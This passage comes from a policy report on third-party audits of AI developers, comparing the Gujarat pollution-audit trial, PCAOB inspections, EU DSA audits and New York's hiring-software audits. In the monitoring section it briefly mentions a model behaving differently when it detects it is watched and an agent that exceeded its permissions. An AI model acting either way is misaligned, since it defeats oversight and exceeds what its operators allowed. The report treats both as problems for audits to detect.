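Homewood and colleagues propose reviews at most once a year, even in their comprehensive version. Staff may follow the rules more carefully when they know a review is coming. This is less of a problem if the review takes place just before a release, when careful behaviour is most useful, but a company will resist anything that might delay the release.

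Continuous monitoring would solve part of the timing problem but weaken security, because every extra person or connection gives a thief another way in. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though the figure is not limited to reviewers. One possible safeguard is a data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction. The auditor would receive a few agreed signals, such as confirmation that a data centre was still running the approved model, and nobody could send commands back through the connection. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. Researchers have tried confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

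Audits also take up staff time. Engineers have to explain their systems, lawyers have to check what the company hands over, and managers have to negotiate the terms. Some of this work is the same for a company with 50 employees as for one with 5,000, so it burdens small developers more. A company can reduce the disruption by having one employee handle the auditor's requests and by doing an internal review beforehand.

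Auditors who stay inside the company learn about changes quickly, but they may lose some independence. Chiodo expects them to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the auditors might help, but each new person would need time to learn how the company works, and few people are qualified. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise it can't audit all of the developers' work.

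Automated monitoring needs fewer people, but it detects only the problems that someone has told it to look for. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of detecting that it is being watched. Steinhardt is not convinced, because sampling past conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Tarnbrook could use both sampling and deliberate tests. Sampling might reveal that an agent exceeded its permissions last week, while a test could reveal what the next model would do with a web browser before customers had access to that model.

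## Who pays and checks the auditors, and what have compulsory audits achieved?

In most audit schemes, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, outsiders assigned the auditors, paid them and rechecked their readings. False reports fell by about 80% and factories polluted less. Compulsory audits of technology companies have few of these safeguards. In the European Union, auditors have reported many breaches at the largest online platforms, but one platform replaced the auditor that had been most critical of it. In New York City, employers decide for themselves whether the audit law covers them, and few have published an audit.

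### When the client pays

Suppose Tarnbrook PBC pays an auditor $1 million a year. If the auditor reports that Tarnbrook skipped its biological tests, Tarnbrook can hire another firm next year. Even without a bribe, the auditor has a reason to settle doubtful questions in the client's favour, because a firm known for doing so will attract more clients. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026, raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment, but it still depends on developers for access.

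The best-known remedy limits the auditor's other business with the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients services such as bookkeeping. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a similar conflict of interest in AI, where a firm evaluates safety controls it helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and wants minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews for assessors. Such rules would probably suit established firms like hers, but she is right that the White House Accord does not define independence.

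Rotation rules require clients to change auditors periodically. The United States requires a new lead partner on a listed company's audit every five years, while the EU generally requires a new firm after ten. A new auditor has no past reports to defend, but the shortage of qualified people would make rotation harder in AI auditing.

Lawmakers could also make every developer pay into a common fund. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $1 million a year from Tarnbrook, roughly what Brundage and colleagues think an audit at moderate assurance would cost. The auditor's fee would no longer depend on Tarnbrook's goodwill. But a lenient firm would still win the work if Tarnbrook chose the auditor, so a third party would also have to choose it.

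Accreditation lets a public body keep out incompetent firms and expel bad ones, but it first has to learn which firms are bad, from inspecting their work or from lawsuits. California has begun accreditation for AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require it for some.

### Who can sue a careless auditor

A client can sue its auditor for careless work, but people who only read the audit report find it harder to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors who had lost money on a computer company sued the firm that had approved its accounts. The California Supreme Court held that auditors owe no general duty of care to outsiders. An outsider can sue over a careless misstatement only if the auditor meant to influence that person or a limited group that includes them. The court feared that under a broader rule, one mistake could expose a firm to losses far out of proportion to its fault.

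Federal law gives more protection to investors who buy shares in a public offering. They can sue an auditor whose opinion on the accounts appears in the registration statement, and the auditor must then prove that it investigated reasonably.

Neither rule would help a chatbot user much, since the user has probably never seen the audit report. Courts may treat physical injury differently. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. If Tarnbrook advertised an auditor's safety seal and a customer who relied on it was injured, the customer's lawyer could make a similar argument. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed organisations from most such claims.

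### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the state regulator. The usual safeguards already in place included recertifying each audit team every two years, limiting it to 15 factories a year, and not letting a firm audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

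The system still worked badly. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a full audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator from 2009. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. For factories under the new rules:

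- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically within ten days or so.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

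Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a perfect score. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully for the factories assigned to them under the new rules. Better incentives, rather than better auditors, seem to explain most of the change.

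About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. They also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator reserved measures such as cutting off electricity for factories far over the limit.

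The trial cannot show which change mattered most because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A well-paid auditor might still take money to lie if nobody rechecks the readings, and an auditor who faces rechecks still gains from a reputation for leniency if factories choose their auditors.

The new rules did not help with factories that avoided audits altogether. About 30% of each group filed no report in the first year, and the share under the new rules was no lower in the second. Factories that filed nothing usually claimed that the requirement did not apply to them.

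### What would carry over to AI developers

The Illinois Act creates the same conflict of interest, since the company also chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat's experience suggests that adding certification and rotation to the Act would not be enough.

Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than rechecking a pollution audit. Two laboratories can measure the sulphur dioxide from the same chimney ten days apart and compare the results with a legal limit. Evaluators testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may use different questions and tools, and the law sets no limit for the results. But many of the facts in an AI audit are simpler to check. A second team could reopen 20% of the records that Tarnbrook's auditor had examined and see whether the tests took place before release. If the auditor's pay depended on the two sets of findings matching, an auditor who skipped the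 work would risk losing money.

Another difficulty is the small number of developers and evaluators. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms shared the work. Perhaps half a dozen US developers are large enough for the Illinois audit, and only a handful of organisations could examine them well. If three evaluators took turns at six developers, each would expect to audit the same client again soon and would have reason to stay on good terms with it. A random draw might also send an evaluator from one developer to its closest rival, which would alarm both companies' lawyers. The body that made the assignments could let a developer object to an evaluator for a stated reason, but it would have to reject objections that the evaluator had been too strict in an earlier audit.

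Nobody could repeat the experiment on AI developers, either, because with three companies in each group, a difference in their safety records could easily be due to chance.

Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory. An honest report on an AI developer will have less effect if the developer faces at most a $1 million penalty.

### How the United States inspects its accountants

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It is a nonprofit corporation that sets standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that conduct them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, appoints its members, and listed companies and brokers fund it through fees. Audit firms still choose and bill their clients as before, but they know that the board may later review an audit.

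Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). National Law Review's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* describes two parallel kinds of inspection. One covers the whole firm, including its independence, its training and how it pays its partners. In the other, inspectors reopen particular audits, 50 to 60 a year at each of the four largest firms (the Big Four), choosing the riskier ones, such as audits of companies that have just made a complicated acquisition.

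The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, which usually means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be right, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, where inspectors found deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rate is a poor guide to ordinary ones.

For the Big Four together, the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. In 2025 it was 8%, according to Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The next two firms, BDO USA and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%.

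*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the Big Four improved so quickly. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of about 17%, and the board has not explained what changed, although it published a staff study of the smaller improvement a year earlier. The inspectors may have changed too. Ellis (2026) reports that over the past year the board's leadership was replaced and its budget cut, under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate. Outsiders cannot easily tell better audits from gentler inspections, because the inspection reports do not name the companies whose audits failed.

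Audit regulators around the world found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected, according to the 2025 survey covered in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. That was down from 47% in 2014 but up from 26% in 2022.

The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them by then, as the PCAOB (2026) did to one firm in March. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the weaknesses. But the board sends its findings to the audit firm rather than the audited company, so a director may never learn that inspectors found fault with the company's own audit unless the audit committee asks.

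### A similar body for AI

Commentators propose borrowing from this system. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, rather than a regulator under White House control. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but thinks oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them.

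An inspector of AI auditors could do useful work straight away. It could reopen an audit of Tarnbrook, check whether the auditor saw the test logs or relied on a manager's account of them, and compare the auditor's work with another's. Because there are only a few audits a year, it could inspect nearly all of them. It would struggle to judge whether the auditor had reached the right conclusion, because AI auditors do not yet have detailed standards like those the PCAOB uses to judge audits.

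A separate board would not automatically be independent of the White House. The PCAOB is not a government agency, but the administration has influenced it through the Securities and Exchange Commission. A board for AI might be better protected if its members served fixed terms and its money came from a levy that the government could not easily cut, though Congress could still change its powers.

### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

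Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor may not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The company sends the report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and later publishes a version of it. If the auditor recommends changes, the company must make them or explain in writing why it won't.

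The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each of the company's duties. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it is partly describing its own work.

| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
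| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look worse than the conclusions because a single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. The fall in negative conclusions suggests some progress, but these percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. They can therefore improve when an auditor stops giving an opinion on a difficult duty, even if the platform changes nothing.

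Something like that happened at X, the social network. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights and public health. X had not properly analysed how its recommendation system and advertising affected these risks, and it could not produce a separate assessment that it claimed to have made. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was investigating the same duties and might reach a different view. It hired BDO for the second round.

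BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In its audit of X, BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation and gave no negative conclusion on any of the others. Its overall opinion was still negative because of the open investigations. On 5 December 2025, shortly after X published the report, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties.

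The law does not require a platform to keep the same auditor, and AliExpress changed its auditor too, so X's motive for changing auditors can only be inferred. That question would not arise if a public body assigned the auditors. The Commission could also tell auditors whether they may withhold conclusions. It opened an evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

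Standards have been weak even where auditors gave an opinion. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. Albert found that most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, not whether the assessment was good. The DSA requires a fresh assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal rules on when to do this, but did not say whether any launch that year had required a fresh assessment. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) also found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data in the first 19 reports.

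The Commission has been slow to follow up. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by the end of 2025, but had concluded only three. It can also act without an auditor's help. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment, although Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025.

The third round of reports appeared in late 2026, though some were still missing at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but only the Commission or a court can make Pornhub change.

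OpenAI will soon have to commission one of these audits. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web, and OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027 (National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The first report will probably come out in 2028, around when the Illinois audits begin. It should cover how ChatGPT handles illegal content and affects minors and users' mental health, but not how OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models.

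### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a low one and keep using the tool.

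Employers first decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Suppose a company uses software to rank 1,000 applicants and a manager interviews the top 50. The company could say that the interview counts for more than the ranking and conclude that it needs no audit, although the software has already eliminated 950 people.

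Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found only five companies with published results after about two months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a larger study, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. By early November 2024, researchers searching for every published audit had found 116.

The low numbers do not prove that most employers were breaking the law, because some do not use such tools and others may have a sound argument that the law does not cover theirs. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which employers are breaking the law. The study also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the common rule-of-thumb threshold below which a ratio suggests possible discrimination. Most tools may be fair, or employers who saw worse numbers may have decided that the law did not apply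 to them.

The city did little to check whether employers complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City officials had looked at 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. When the staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

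The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better training and more use of technical experts. It declined to look proactively for violations or to fully investigate the 17 that the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it would benefit from the stronger enforcement they tell employers to expect.

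The EU avoids much of this uncertainty because the Commission names the services that the DSA covers. A company can challenge the decision in court, as Amazon and Zalando did without success, but it cannot decide for itself that it is exempt. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services with an audit duty had published a report. This rate is not directly comparable with New York's, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers there needed an audit. EU regulators at least knew which reports were missing.

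The Illinois Act is closer to New York's approach, since no official publishes a list of covered developers. OpenAI or Google could hardly deny being large enough. A smaller company could argue that its latest model used just under 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders could not check without its computing records. A public register of developers, with a duty to report large training runs, would help the attorney general identify which developers the Act covers.

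### False comfort and the advantage to large firms

Critics worry that audits reassure people without making anyone safer. The European reports give this worry some support. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not show whether platforms are keeping their users safe, and anyone who looked only for negative conclusions about X in 2025 would have found none. A New York job applicant who sees a ratio of 0.9 may also trust hiring software more than the evidence warrants, since the employers with the worst tools may have published nothing.

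The strongest evidence that audits change conduct is the pollution survey in Gujarat, because the researchers measured the factories' emissions directly instead of relying on the auditors' reports. The European evidence is weaker because the platforms chose the auditors who gave the improving scores, but it does include some specific changes. Snapchat's latest risk assessment, for example, newly covers access by under-13s and the recruitment of children into crime, two dangers that relate to the EU's guidelines on protecting children.

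An honest audit also seems to work only if someone will act on it. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat cut their pollution when they expected penalties, while Pornhub has received the same bad rating twice and kept its policy. A badly designed audit can be worse than none if officials rely on the report instead of checking for themselves.

Compulsory audits could also help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals. A $1 million audit would barely affect Tarnbrook, but it would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The Illinois and EU laws exempt companies of that size, so the direct burden is small. The indirect burden may be larger if business customers come to expect an audit from every supplier. Desai, who sells assurance, warns that it could become too expensive for smaller developers.

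The audit profession may become concentrated faster than the AI industry. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, and the Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. If licences for AI auditors require the insurance, paperwork and quality departments of a global accounting firm, nonprofits such as METR could lose work that they understand better than the accounting firms do. A regulator could avoid this by licensing the kind of joint team that Homewood and colleagues propose.
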